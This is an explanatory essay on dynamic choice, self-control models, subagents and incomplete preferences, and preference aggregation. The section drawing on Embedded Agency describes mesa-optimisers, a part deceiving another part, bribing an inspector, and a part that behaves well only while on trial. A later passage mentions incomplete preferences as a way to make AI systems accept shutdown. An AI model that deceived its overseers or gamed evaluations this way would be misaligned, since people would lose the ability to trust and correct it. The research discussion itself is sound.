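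A *naive* chooser picks whatever plan looks best at each moment and ignores that his preferences will change. He starts taking the drug, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what he will want later and considers only plans that he will actually carry out. He sees that he wouldn't stop, so he never starts. Strotz described both types and called the second one's method "consistent planning". The philosopher Edward McClennen described a third type, the *resolute* chooser, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). This chooser is the only one who gets the outcome all three wanted at the start, which was to take the drug and then stop. He stops because he had decided to, even though by then he would prefer to go on.

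A sophisticated chooser can sometimes do better by restricting their later self. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. In the example with rewards of 50 and 100, the woman can see ten days ahead that she will take the 50. At that point she would give up 43 of the 100 to lock in the larger reward, because she values the remaining 57 at 57/12.5 ≈ 4.56, slightly more than the 50 at 50/11 ≈ 4.55. A naive chooser would pay nothing, since she expects to wait anyway. Ainslie has found that some pigeons peck a key whose only effect is to prevent a later temptation.

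Resolute choice takes no resources or physical restraint, but it relies on the later self to cooperate. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, one of the cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), makes it hard to say why the later self would. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. Whether you get the money is settled before the time comes to drink, and you don't have to drink to keep it, so by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink. If you know this at midnight, you can't easily form the intention, and without it you don't get the money.

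McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier reply that it is rational to drink. They judge a way of making decisions by how well it serves a person's concerns overall, and only people who carry out such plans get the million. Many philosophers find this implausible, because the drinker makes himself ill for nothing. Michael Bratman's reason for sticking to a plan is that one would later regret abandoning it. This works well for someone who keeps postponing her retirement savings. It gives less support to drinking the toxin, since someone who already has the money and avoids the illness has little to regret.

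Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that plans are so important. Someone who takes a break from writing a memo to browse the web can always browse for another second and still finish the memo, but she won't finish if she reasons that way all afternoon. She only has to stop early enough to finish, whether or not she planned when to stop.

Ainslie objects that resolute choice explains only how people keep plans they don't reconsider. Sometimes people weigh a temptation again and still resist it. Bundling gives the later self a reason to resist based on her own present preferences. But it works only if the choice belongs to a series, so it doesn't help with the toxin puzzle if nothing like it will ever happen again.

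### One long-run self and many short-run selves

In Ainslie's account, the selves all discount in the same way and disagree only because they are at different points in time. *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine (2006), instead describes a game between one patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves, each of which acts in a single period and cares about nothing after it. All the selves value what happens within a period in the same way. In each period, the long-run self moves first and can change the short-run self's preferences, but doing so reduces utility for them both. The short-run self then does whatever it now likes best. In the simplest version, the loss in utility is the difference in utility between the most tempting option and the option taken, multiplied by a constant that is larger when self-control is harder.

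Because the long-run self can predict exactly how the short-run self will respond, the game has the same solution as an ordinary decision problem. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the conflicting selves together behave like a single agent who maximises total utility minus the costs of self-control, a term that an agent with no internal conflict wouldn't need.

The model predicts that a person will spend a small windfall received in cash but save most of it if it goes into a bank account. Suppose a woman decides at the bank how much to take to a nightclub. There is nothing to buy at the bank, so the short-run self faces no temptation, and the long-run self can withdraw the right amount, say $300. At the club she unexpectedly receives more cash. Without a self-control problem she would save nearly all of it, but saving at the club takes restraint. If the constant is 0.35, an extra dollar of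 spending counts for 1.35 times its usual value. Fudenberg and Levine assume logarithmic utility, so the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to her spending, and she starts to save only when her spending reaches about 1.35 × $300 = $405. She therefore spends all of any windfall up to about $105.

Finding that people do this would not show that they have two kinds of self. Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge that quasi-hyperbolic discounting gives the same prediction if its parameter has the right value. In *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) also report that their earlier model's results depend too much on exactly when decisions take place, and even on whether the modeller inserts extra periods in which nobody does anything. The problem disappears if the short-run selves care at least a little about the future.

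Ainslie objects to the fixed division of roles. A wish for revenge on a rival is impulsive compared with a wish for good long-term relationships, but carrying it out also requires restraining the urge to act too soon. The same interest therefore has to play both roles, which it couldn't do if planning and acting belonged to two selves with different abilities. He also doubts that self-control takes more effort as the temptation grows. Orthodox Jews who smoke during the week but never on the Sabbath report that abstaining on that day takes little effort. In his theory, this is because the rule is so secure that they don't seriously expect to break it.

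Fudenberg and Levine consider it an advantage that their model usually gives a single prediction. Ainslie thinks no theory can predict a single choice from a person's incentives alone, because her choice also depends on which excuses she accepts and what she expects of herself. This dependence fits the way a resolution can suddenly collapse, but it makes his theory harder to test.

### Parts that act at the same time

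Parts can also conflict while operating at the same time. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use the term *subsystem alignment* for the problem of making sure that an agent's parts don't work against one another or pursue goals that the whole doesn't have. In their deliberately crude example, one part of an agent wants only accurate beliefs, and the other acts on the world and uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may find it easier to deceive the first part than to achieve its own goal.

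One reason an agent might have parts with conflicting goals is that dividing a task may be the only efficient way to do it. An agent that builds houses might set up a subagent to build the stairs. If that subagent cares only about stairs, it will want them even after the client has decided on a bungalow, and it may compete for timber needed elsewhere in the house. The agent needs a part that cares about stairs only to the extent that they contribute to a good house.

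Giving every part the full goal would defeat the purpose of dividing the task, which was to give each part a smaller problem. The stair-builder would have to work out what makes a good house in order to decide about a banister, and the agent would have a second house-building agent inside it. A shared goal also wouldn't guarantee coordination. The two departments shared a goal, but each assumed that the other had called the customer.

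The stair-builder therefore needs a simpler goal that is still tied to the house, and simpler goals are easy to exploit. If the agent rewards the stair-builder for a good report from an inspector, bribing the inspector may be easier than building good stairs. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they use it as a target.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a partial remedy from Daniel Dewey. The agent judges each plan's predicted results by the inspector's present standards, instead of rewarding the part for the report it eventually gets. Bribery then scores badly, because an honest inspector would disapprove of a plan that ends with a bribed inspector and bad stairs. But those standards still have to describe good stairs correctly, and people often can't say exactly what they want.

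Parts with their own goals can also appear without anyone designing them. When people don't know how to solve a problem directly, they may search through many possible solutions and keep one that works well. Machine learning works this way, and a sufficiently powerful search might find a solution that itself pursues a goal. Demski and Garrabrant call such a solution a *mesa-optimiser*. Its goal must have led to good results on the cases used in the search, but it can differ from the search's goal. For example, a search for a good pizza-maker might produce something that likes kneading dough and chopping vegetables. Their example from nature is evolution, which selects organisms for reproducing but has produced animals that want many other things.

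### Controlling a part or trusting it

An agent can control a part whose goals differ from its own by restricting what it can do, checking its work and replacing it if it disobeys. For example, a company may forbid a department to sign large contracts without approval. This rule prevents some bad contracts but delays many good ones. Another weakness is that control depends on how capable the controller is compared with the part. Fudenberg and Levine assume that the long-run self can get the short-run self to do anything if it accepts a large enough loss. Demski and Garrabrant advise against relying on such an assumption for intelligent parts unless there is a strong reason to think that the whole can always outsmart them.

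Alternatively, the agent can select a part that wants to be honest and to help the whole, and so can be trusted with more freedom. That part can use its full abilities, including in situations that no rule covers. But the agent has to know that the part really has these goals. Good behaviour during a trial is weak evidence of them, because a part that knows it is on trial may behave well to be kept, and stop once the trial is over.

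Demski and Garrabrant show how little testing can prove in the worst case. Suppose you want a program that prints only 1s, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. You can't understand the code, so you run the program and watch. Some programs will print 1s for a very long time and then print a 0. To be certain that a program of a given length will never print a 0, you would have to watch for longer than the longest such delay among programs of that length. As the length increases, this waiting time grows faster than any function a computer could calculate. Looking at the average program instead doesn't help, because even if all the others were easy to check, the longest delay divided by the number of programs would still grow faster than any such function. Restricting the search to fast programs doesn't help either.

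This result applies to arbitrary programs that nobody can read. If you could read the code, you might easily recognise a program that only prints 1s. Demski and Garrabrant think that subsystem alignment may not be very difficult for parts that people design entirely, or for subgoals that an agent sets up deliberately. But they doubt that anyone can design every part this way, because if a problem is hard enough, people eventually don't know how to divide it further, and the rest has to be trial and error.

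## A committee in which every member has a veto

An agent whose parts want different things can protect all of them by making a change only when no part objects. Suppose two people share a pizza. One wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and neither cares about the other's topping. If they have a plain cheese pizza and someone offers to swap it for a mushroom one, neither objects, so they accept. If someone then offers to swap the mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one, the mushroom lover refuses. The pepperoni lover would refuse the opposite swap, so they keep whichever of the two they already have.

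John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) uses this veto committee to question the common argument that an agent either acts as if it were maximising a utility function or wastes resources. The committee seems to do neither. A utility maximiser would swap pepperoni for mushroom if mushroom had the higher utility, and would do so for a single cent if the two had equal utility, but the committee refuses even with the cent. Yet nobody can charge it for a series of swaps that ends where it began, as happened to the purchasing department that kept changing suppliers. The committee's preferences are incomplete, which means that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor values them equally.

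### Building the committee

Wentworth argues that any agent without circular preferences behaves like some veto committee, and that the committee is finite if the agent has finitely many options. One can draw each option as a point, with an arrow to every option the agent prefers to it. Because the preferences are not circular, one can list the options so that every arrow points forward. In the pizza example, the list could be cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both toppings. It could also be cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, both toppings, because no arrow connects pepperoni and mushroom.

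We can assign each possible list to a committee member, whose utility for an option is its place on the list. If the agent prefers B to A, B comes later on every list, and all the members approve a change from A to B. If the agent doesn't rank A and B, A comes later on at least one list, and the member with that list vetoes the change.

Most of these members are usually unnecessary. Mathematicians call the smallest sufficient number of members the *order dimension* of the preferences, because each member's utility can serve as a coordinate, and the committee accepts a change only if no coordinate falls. For the four pizzas, the order dimension is two.

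With three toppings, the smallest committee that matches an agent's choices can have three members. Suppose an agent always accepts an extra topping but never gives one up, even for two others. A committee with one defender for each topping behaves like this, and no smaller committee does. Someone has to veto swapping mushroom alone for pepperoni and olives, and someone has to veto swapping pepperoni alone for mushroom and olives. No member vetoes an extra topping, so every member ranks pepperoni and olives at least as high as pepperoni alone, and mushroom and olives at least as high as mushroom alone. A member who cast both vetoes would therefore have to rank mushroom above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom, which is impossible. The same argument applies to every pair of toppings, so the committee needs a different member to defend each one.

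By the same reasoning, ten toppings require ten members. A committee of ten is a short description of an agent that chooses among 1,024 possible pizzas. But the proof uses only the ten pizzas with one topping and the ten with all but one, so a menu of just those twenty would also require ten members. A committee half as large as the menu hardly simplifies anything, and the reason for ascribing goals to parts was to have a short way to predict behaviour.

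### Committees that choose between gambles

The members so far only rank options, but choices between gambles also depend on how strong the members' preferences are. In 2004, the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a similar theorem for gambles. The standard theory derives expected utility from a few assumptions about preferences, including completeness and *independence*. Independence says that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a gamble with A as one of its prizes to the same gamble with B in its place. Dubra and his colleagues dropped completeness and kept the rest. They showed that the agent then has a set of utility functions, each of which acts as a member with a veto. The agent considers one gamble at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

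Two members can rank every certain outcome the same way and still disagree about a gamble. Suppose both give plain cheese a utility of 0 and a pizza with both toppings 10, but the first gives mushroom 1 and the second gives it 9. If they have a mushroom pizza and can exchange it for a coin toss between the other two pizzas, which has an expected utility of 5, the first will accept and the second will refuse. So a committee may need more members once it has to consider gambles.

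Economists apply the same idea to beliefs. An agent that follows the Bewley unanimity rule, as Faro and Lefort (2019) call it in *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality*, has one utility function but several probability distributions. It ranks one option above another only if the first has higher expected utility under every distribution.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) questions the independence assumption. Suppose two people have a pizza worth 4 to each of them, and they can exchange it for a coin toss between two other pizzas, one worth 10 to the first person and 0 to the second, the other worth 0 to the first and 10 to the second. Each expects 5 from the toss, so both approve, although each would veto the pizza worth nothing to them if someone offered it directly. This violates the principle of *negative dominance*, which says that an agent should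 prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. The paper proves that incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of options can't satisfy both this principle and independence. The coin toss makes sense as a fair way for two people to settle a disagreement, but it is stranger for one agent to want a gamble when it doesn't prefer any of the prizes to what it has.

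### A market without a representative agent

Financial markets are Wentworth's main example of a committee whose members are real. Two traders might start with 100 each. The first always keeps 80 per cent of her wealth in shares and the rest in bonds, and the second keeps 20 per cent of his in shares. Together they hold 100 in shares and 100 in bonds. They then bet 50 against each other on an election. If the first trader wins, she has 150 and the second has 50, so together they want to hold 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 50 = 130 in shares. If she loses, they want to hold 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 150 = 70.

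At the same prices and with the same total wealth, the pair therefore buys 30 worth of shares from outsiders in one case and sells 30 worth in the other. No utility function over the pair's total holdings predicts both trades. Economists say such a market has no *representative agent*, a single utility maximiser whose choices match those of the whole market. If both traders kept 80 per cent in shares, the pair's combined trades wouldn't depend on who won the bet, and the pair would have a representative agent.

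A market's preferences depend on its history, because that history determines how wealth is distributed among the traders. Wentworth compares the market to a traveller in New York who would rather stay there if he came from Washington, but would rather go on to Boston if he came from Philadelphia. His preferences look inconsistent unless "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" are treated as separate states. He can't move from one to the other, so he never has to rank them. Similarly, a market never chooses between two distributions of wealth, because the traders who would lose from a change would refuse it. Once the states include who owns what, the construction works again, with the traders as the committee.

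### Behaving like a committee and being one

Wentworth takes the theorem as support for the idea that a human mind consists of subagents that negotiate with one another. He expects that anyone who could scan a whole brain and work out what it was optimising would find several optimisers with different utilities rather than one. But the theorem establishes only that an agent's choices match those of a committee. Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, uses a single decision-maker with incomplete preferences to explain why people tend to keep what they have. A preference can also be missing for simpler reasons. A woman may be unable to rank two pensions because she hasn't read the terms, and it would be a mistake to conclude that different parts of her prefer different pensions.

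Another objection is that the theorem's conclusion comes entirely from the voting rule. Three parts that decide by majority can have circular preferences as a group, even if each part's own ranking is consistent. The theorem rules out circular preferences because every member can veto a change, and finding subagents in a mind wouldn't show that it follows this rule. In the comments on *Why Subagents?*, one reader asks why the parts of a mind would need unanimity rather than a majority. Another replies that only some parts are strong enough to block a given decision, and that those parts look like a unanimous committee. This is plausible, but then one has to know which parts can block which decisions, and the theorem doesn't provide that information.

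Wentworth accepts that the structure matters more than the subagents, but he has suggested an evolutionary reason to expect minds to contain real subagents. If a mind is already a veto committee, most small changes to it produce another veto committee, which still won't waste resources on choices that lead back to where it started, whereas most small changes to a mind built differently would remove that protection. Nobody has tested this conjecture.

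Real members would also be able to do something that the committee in the theorem never does, which is to make a deal.

### The pizza contract

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell credit Nate Soares with changing Wentworth's mind in 2023 by convincing him that a veto committee can follow a dominated strategy. They took up the question because Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI systems that would let people shut them down.

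In their example, David and John share a pizza. David gives mushroom a utility of 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3, while John gives mushroom 2, pepperoni 3 and anchovy 1. Suppose they have a mushroom pizza, and the only swaps on offer are mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap because it would take him from 2 to 1. If they already had anchovy, David would veto the second because it would take him from 3 to 2. So they keep the mushroom pizza, although both prefer pepperoni.

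They could do better by signing a contract in advance. John would promise not to veto a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David would promise not to veto a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Whether this is fair depends on how often each promise applies. If mushroom pizzas were rare, David would give up many anchovy pizzas and get few in return. Wentworth and Lorell therefore choose at random which promises take effect, with probabilities that leave the expected number of anchovy pizzas unchanged.

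Suppose David and John start with cheese and receive three offers to trade whatever pizza they have for one of the other four, each equally likely. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible series of offers. Without a contract, they end up with mushroom in four of these, the ones that begin with mushroom and then contain only mushroom and anchovy. They end up with anchovy in nine. If only John gave up his veto, they would end up with anchovy in 13, and if both did, in 7. So John should always give up his veto and David should give up his with probability 2/3, which keeps the expected number at 13 × 1/3 + 7 × 2/3 = 9.

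| Final pizza | David's utility | John's utility | Cases out of 64, no contract | Average out of 64, with contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 37 | 37 |

The contract replaces three mushroom pizzas with three pepperoni pizzas and changes nothing else. Both men gain, and their average utility rises from about 3.23 to 3.28.

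Wentworth and Lorell think the same trick works whenever an agent prefers B to A and can't rank a third option, C, against either. They call such preferences *strongly incomplete*. If an agent has no such trio of options, its missing preferences behave like ties. Suppose it prefers B to A and doesn't rank A against C. It must then rank B against C, because otherwise its preferences would be strongly incomplete. It can't prefer C to B, because it would then also prefer C to A. So it prefers B to C, just as it would if A and C were tied. One can therefore sort the options into groups of equals and give each group a utility. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent that avoids dominated strategies will end up maximising a utility function, unless its parts fail to agree on a bargain.

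They present this as an intuitive argument rather than a full proof, and it depends on several assumptions:

- David and John are short-sighted when they trade. John judges the anchovy offer only by the pizza he would get now, yet he signs the contract for the sake of later pizzas. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this is odd for a person, but it makes sense if a designer or evolution sets an agent's preferences in advance. If John did look ahead, he might value a mushroom pizza for what he could later get for it, and that value would change as the offers ran out. The contract would then have to specify a whole policy.
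- They have the same beliefs about future offers. If David expects far more pepperoni offers than John does, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive. They could still bet on their disagreement or insure each other, which might rescue the deal.
- Something enforces the contract. When the anchovy offer comes, John would do better by breaking his promise. A court can hold a trader to a contract, but it is less clear what would hold one desire to a bargain with another. In Ainslie's account of willpower, such bargains last only as long as the person expects to keep them.

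The argument should apply to markets too. Wentworth and Lorell challenge economists by arguing that if a market has no representative agent, its traders are missing out on gains, and someone could charge a fee for arranging the contracts that would secure them. This follows if the traders share beliefs and contracts cost little to write. Otherwise, a market can lack a representative agent without offering anyone an easy profit.

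### The Caprice Rule

Thornley replied that the fault lies in one way of choosing, the short-sighted veto, and not in incomplete preferences themselves. He proposed the Caprice Rule instead. An agent following this rule rejects a series of trades if another available series leads to a result that is at least as good by all the agent's utility functions and better by at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the remaining series.

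Suppose a single agent has both David's and John's utility functions, and knows that the shop will swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. It can end up with any of the three pizzas. The rule excludes keeping the mushroom pizza, because pepperoni is better by both functions. The agent makes the first swap, then either keeps the anchovy pizza or swaps it for pepperoni. It avoids the dominated outcome without a contract, and it still doesn't rank anchovy against pepperoni.

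The rule also prevents the opposite mistake. Suppose the shop offers to swap the agent's mushroom pizza for an anchovy one, and then the anchovy one for a cold mushroom pizza. An agent that chose arbitrarily at each step might accept both offers and end up with a worse version of what it started with. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule never ends up with something worse than an option it has turned down.

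Thornley thinks this leaves Wentworth and Lorell with a dilemma. If the agent can foresee which trades it will be offered, it can use the Caprice Rule and lose nothing. If it can't, it will never know what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. He compares it to someone who didn't buy a lottery ticket that, unknown to him, would have won. The pressure to change the agent's preferences has to come from someone who can foresee more than the agent can, such as a designer.

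Even a designer doesn't always gain by filling in a missing preference. Suppose a short-sighted agent picks mushroom over anchovy with probability p. Half the time, picking anchovy would have led to an even better mushroom pizza, and the other half, picking mushroom would have led to an even better anchovy pizza. The agent misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is. So the designer gains only if they also expect some opportunities to come up more often than others.

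### When the agent can't be sure of later trades

Wentworth answered that looking ahead isn't enough, because an agent can plan carefully and still not know which trades it will be offered. When David and John are offered anchovy for mushroom, they don't know whether a pepperoni offer will follow. He thinks small decision trees, in which the agent knows every possible trade in advance, make the Caprice Rule look better than it would in a world with many possible trades.

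Thornley extended the rule to this case by treating the uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose the pepperoni offer will follow with probability 0.6 and the agent would accept it. Swapping mushroom for anchovy is then worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 by David's utilities and 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 by John's. Keeping the mushroom pizza is worth 1 to David and 2 to John, so the agent must swap. If the probability is only 0.4, the swap is worth 2.6 by David's utilities and 1.8 by John's. It is then better than keeping mushroom for David but worse for John, so the agent may do either.

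Thornley and one of his critics disagree about whether the agent follows a dominated strategy if it keeps the mushroom pizza when the pepperoni offer would have come. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) gives a standard definition: a strategy is dominated if another available strategy does at least as well whatever happens and better in some event. Swapping would get the agent either pepperoni, which it prefers to mushroom, or anchovy, which it can't rank against mushroom. The critic thinks swapping is therefore the better strategy, because it never does worse. Thornley disagrees, because "not worse" doesn't mean "at least as good" when preferences are incomplete. By John's utilities, swapping is more likely to lead to a loss than a gain.

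He supports this with the example of someone who can't decide between being an accountant and being a musician. She doesn't have to accept a gamble that will probably make her a musician just because it might instead make her an accountant with an extra dollar of salary. The critic's principle would also lead to circular preferences. Suppose small differences in quality don't settle the choice between anchovy and mushroom pizza. Under the principle, an ordinary anchovy pizza beats a gamble between a worse anchovy pizza and a better mushroom one. That gamble beats an ordinary mushroom pizza, which beats a gamble between a worse mushroom pizza and a better anchovy one. This last gamble beats the ordinary anchovy pizza.

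How to rank gambles when preferences are incomplete is still disputed. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds a mushroom pizza and which holds an anchovy one, and someone puts a euro in the left box. The left box offers the same chance of each pizza as the right box, plus a euro. But however the coin lands, its contents aren't better than the right box's, because adding a euro to one pizza doesn't make it better than the other. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that one must prefer the left box in such cases. Their argument doesn't settle the pizza dispute, but like Thornley's reply, it gives more weight to a gamble's overall chances than to how the results compare in each event.

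### Dynamic Strong Maximality

The Caprice Rule was proposed in an online discussion and needed a proof. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley had already used a choice between a diving holiday and a safari to argue that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves a more general result for a closely related rule.

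Petersen starts from Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices that Richard Bradley proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The agent first rejects every option it likes less than some other option. Then it rejects any option it considers exactly as good as one it has rejected, and chooses freely from the rest. Suppose someone prefers a fresh pizza to a cold one, considers the cold one exactly as good as a burnt one, and has never compared the burnt one with the fresh one. She rejects the cold pizza and therefore the burnt one too.

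*Dynamic Strong Maximality* applies this rule to plans. At each point, the agent finds the plans that are still open to it and acceptable under the rule. It then picks one that wasn't worse than any of the others when it made its earlier choices. The earlier choices matter only when its present preferences leave the decision open, so the agent never has to choose something it likes less. An agent that has given up a mushroom pizza for anchovy will refuse to trade the anchovy for a cold mushroom pizza, because it could have kept the warm one.

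Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain that it could have foreseen. The agent's preferences needn't be transitive, so long as no cycle of preferences contains a strict one. The result covers naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers. For naive choosers facing uncertainty, Petersen also assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The proofs place no limit on the size of the decision tree, which answers part of Wentworth's complaint about small trees. If the agent is wrong about which trades are possible, it may still miss a better outcome, but so may an agent with complete preferences.

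The rule lets the agent avoid dominated plans, but this would be less of an achievement if the rule also gradually turned the agent into an ordinary utility maximiser. That could happen if each choice ruled out others until none were left open. Petersen argues that it doesn't happen when the agent considers all its possible choices in advance. A mule that can't rank hay against water may pick either one, and its destination is predictable once it starts walking towards the hay, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay.

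An agent can lose some of its freedom when it faces choices it never considered. Suppose it turned down a warm mushroom pizza for anchovy and now unexpectedly has to choose between a different anchovy pizza and a cold mushroom one. It doesn't rank these two, but it has to take the anchovy pizza because it gave up something better than the cold mushroom. Petersen shows that this loss has a limit. If the options are sorted into classes so that the agent can rank any two in the same class but none in different classes, at least one option from each class will always remain open, however many choices the agent faces. If no new options appear, the agent loses no freedom.

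This limit applies only if the options divide into such classes. David and John's full menu doesn't, because their committee ranks both mushroom and anchovy above cheese but doesn't rank them against each other. Without cheese and sausage, mushroom and pepperoni form one class and anchovy forms another, so pepperoni and anchovy both remain possible choices.

In the discussion of Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that this only moves the problem to the beginning. Once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as if its preferences were complete, and what it does matters more to someone trying to control it than what it might have done. Petersen replied that the plan doesn't reveal a lasting preference. An agent that chooses anchovy over both an ordinary and an improved mushroom pizza may choose the improved mushroom next time. Anchovy and the improved mushroom can't be treated as tied either,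 because the agent would then choose an improved anchovy pizza over the improved mushroom every time, and it may not. Wentworth's description is accurate for an agent that makes one plan and follows it to the end, but predicting what the agent would do if it faced a new choice requires Petersen's.

The two sides also assume different kinds of agent. Wentworth and Lorell need parts that consider each trade separately and can block it, and something far-sighted that can bind those parts beforehand. Thornley and Petersen need an agent that compares whole plans, remembers what it gave up and doesn't mind which of several unranked results it gets. Petersen states that such an agent needn't contain any subagents. If John and David were real members, the Caprice Rule could leave John worse off. He would give up the mushroom pizza in the hope of pepperoni, and the rule would then allow the group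 to stop at anchovy, the result his veto was meant to prevent.

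## Adding up the members' utilities

A veto committee protects each of its members, but it leaves some pairs of options unranked. A group that has to rank every pair must sometimes decide against one member for the sake of another. Harsanyi (1955) argued in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* that if such a group handles risk consistently and respects unanimous preferences, it must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

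### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has four premises:

1. Each member is an expected utility maximiser.
2. The group is also an expected utility maximiser, with a utility function of its own.
3. The members and the group all assign the same probabilities to events.
4. If every member considers A at least as good as B, so does the group. If at least one of them also prefers A, the group prefers A.

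It follows that the group's utility for any outcome is

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where u₁ is the first member's utility, w₁ is that member's weight, and so on. The formula may also include a constant, which makes no difference to any choice. The result is surprising because the fourth premise applies only when nobody disagrees, yet the conclusion covers every disagreement. For example, it rules out a group that gives extra priority to whichever member is worst off.

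Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which later authors repaired. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, give a version that needs little mathematics. Suppose a company with two departments is considering four projects:

| Project | Utility to sales | Utility to production | Utility to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 3 |
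| D | 3 | 3 | ? |

A coin toss between A and B is worth 2 to each department, and so is a coin toss between C and D. Both departments are indifferent between the two tosses, so the company must be too. The first toss is worth (8 + 4)/2 = 6 to the company. The second must also be worth 6, so D must be worth 9.

Two weights and a constant can match any utilities the company might have for the first three projects. Here the weights are 2 for sales and 1 for production, and the constant is zero. The same weights give D a utility of 2 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 9, as unanimity required. Any further project would work the same way, because there are always two gambles involving it and the first three projects that leave both departments indifferent between them.

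The fourth premise also makes the weights positive in this example. Production is indifferent between project C and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of A and a 1/4 chance of B, since each is worth 1 to it. Sales prefers the gamble, which is worth 3 to it, to C, which is worth 1, so the company must prefer the gamble too. It couldn't if the weight on sales were zero or negative.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if a group violates unanimity only slightly, its utility is still close to a weighted sum of its members' utilities. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) credits Danan, Gajdos and Tallon with a version of the aggregation theorem for incomplete preferences. In this version, each member may have several utility functions and, like a veto committee, prefers one option to another only when all of them agree. Each of the group's utility functions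 must then be a weighted sum that uses one function from each member.

The theorem extends to groups within groups. Suppose that whenever two separate groups both prefer A to B, the larger group they form also prefers A. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) proves that, under some further conditions, each person's utility then has the same weight in every group they belong to. A company would therefore make the same choices whether it added up its employees' utilities within each department and then added the department totals, or added up all the employees' utilities at once.

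### Choosing the weights

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. An agent's choices determine its utilities only up to a choice of scale, just as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If all of the sales department's utilities were multiplied by ten, they would still describe the department's choices, but its weight would have to be divided by ten to keep the company's choices the same. So "equal weights" has no meaning until someone decides how to compare one member's gains with another's.

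The group's behaviour may not reveal the weights either. If two members have identical utilities, weights of 2 and 1 produce the same choices as 1 and 2, or even 4 and −1. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) makes this point about members whose utilities are not independent of one another.

Harsanyi saw his theorem as a defence of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the utility in his theorem describes how people choose between gambles and may not measure their well-being. Someone who prefers one certain cake to an even chance of two or none may dislike risk and still enjoy a second cake as much as the first. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that "well-being" had no exact scale before decision theory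 supplied one, so Harsanyi was free to adopt it. She accepts that he established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. This dispute matters less for predicting a composite agent's choices, because the weighted sum predicts them whatever the utilities measure.

Peitler and Schlag propose giving each member's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, then adding the utilities with equal weights. The choice of scale can reverse a decision. In their example, a monopolist sells to equal numbers of students and adults. If it charges each group a separate price, the students gain $10,000 from their purchases and the adults gain $61,250. If it must charge everyone the same price, the students gain $2,500 and the adults $80,000. In dollars, the single price has the higher total, $82,500 to $71,250. But each group would gain the most if the monopolist charged only what the product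 costs to make. Separate prices give each group 0.25 of that best-case gain, while the single price gives the students about 0.06 of theirs and the adults about 0.33. On this scale, separate prices have the higher total, 0.50 to 0.39.

They apply the same method to a person's successive selves. Suppose someone has a cake to eat over two days. The Monday self values eating on Tuesday half as much as eating on Monday, while the Tuesday self cares only about Tuesday. Let the value of eating an amount be its square root. Deciding alone, the Monday self would eat 80 per cent of the cake on Monday. Scaling both selves' utilities from 0 to 1 and adding them gives a best plan that saves about 72 per cent for Tuesday. It saves so much because both selves value eating on Tuesday, but only the Monday self values eating on Monday. Peitler and Schlag warn that this result depends on assuming that later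 selves don't care about the past, an assumption they leave to future research.

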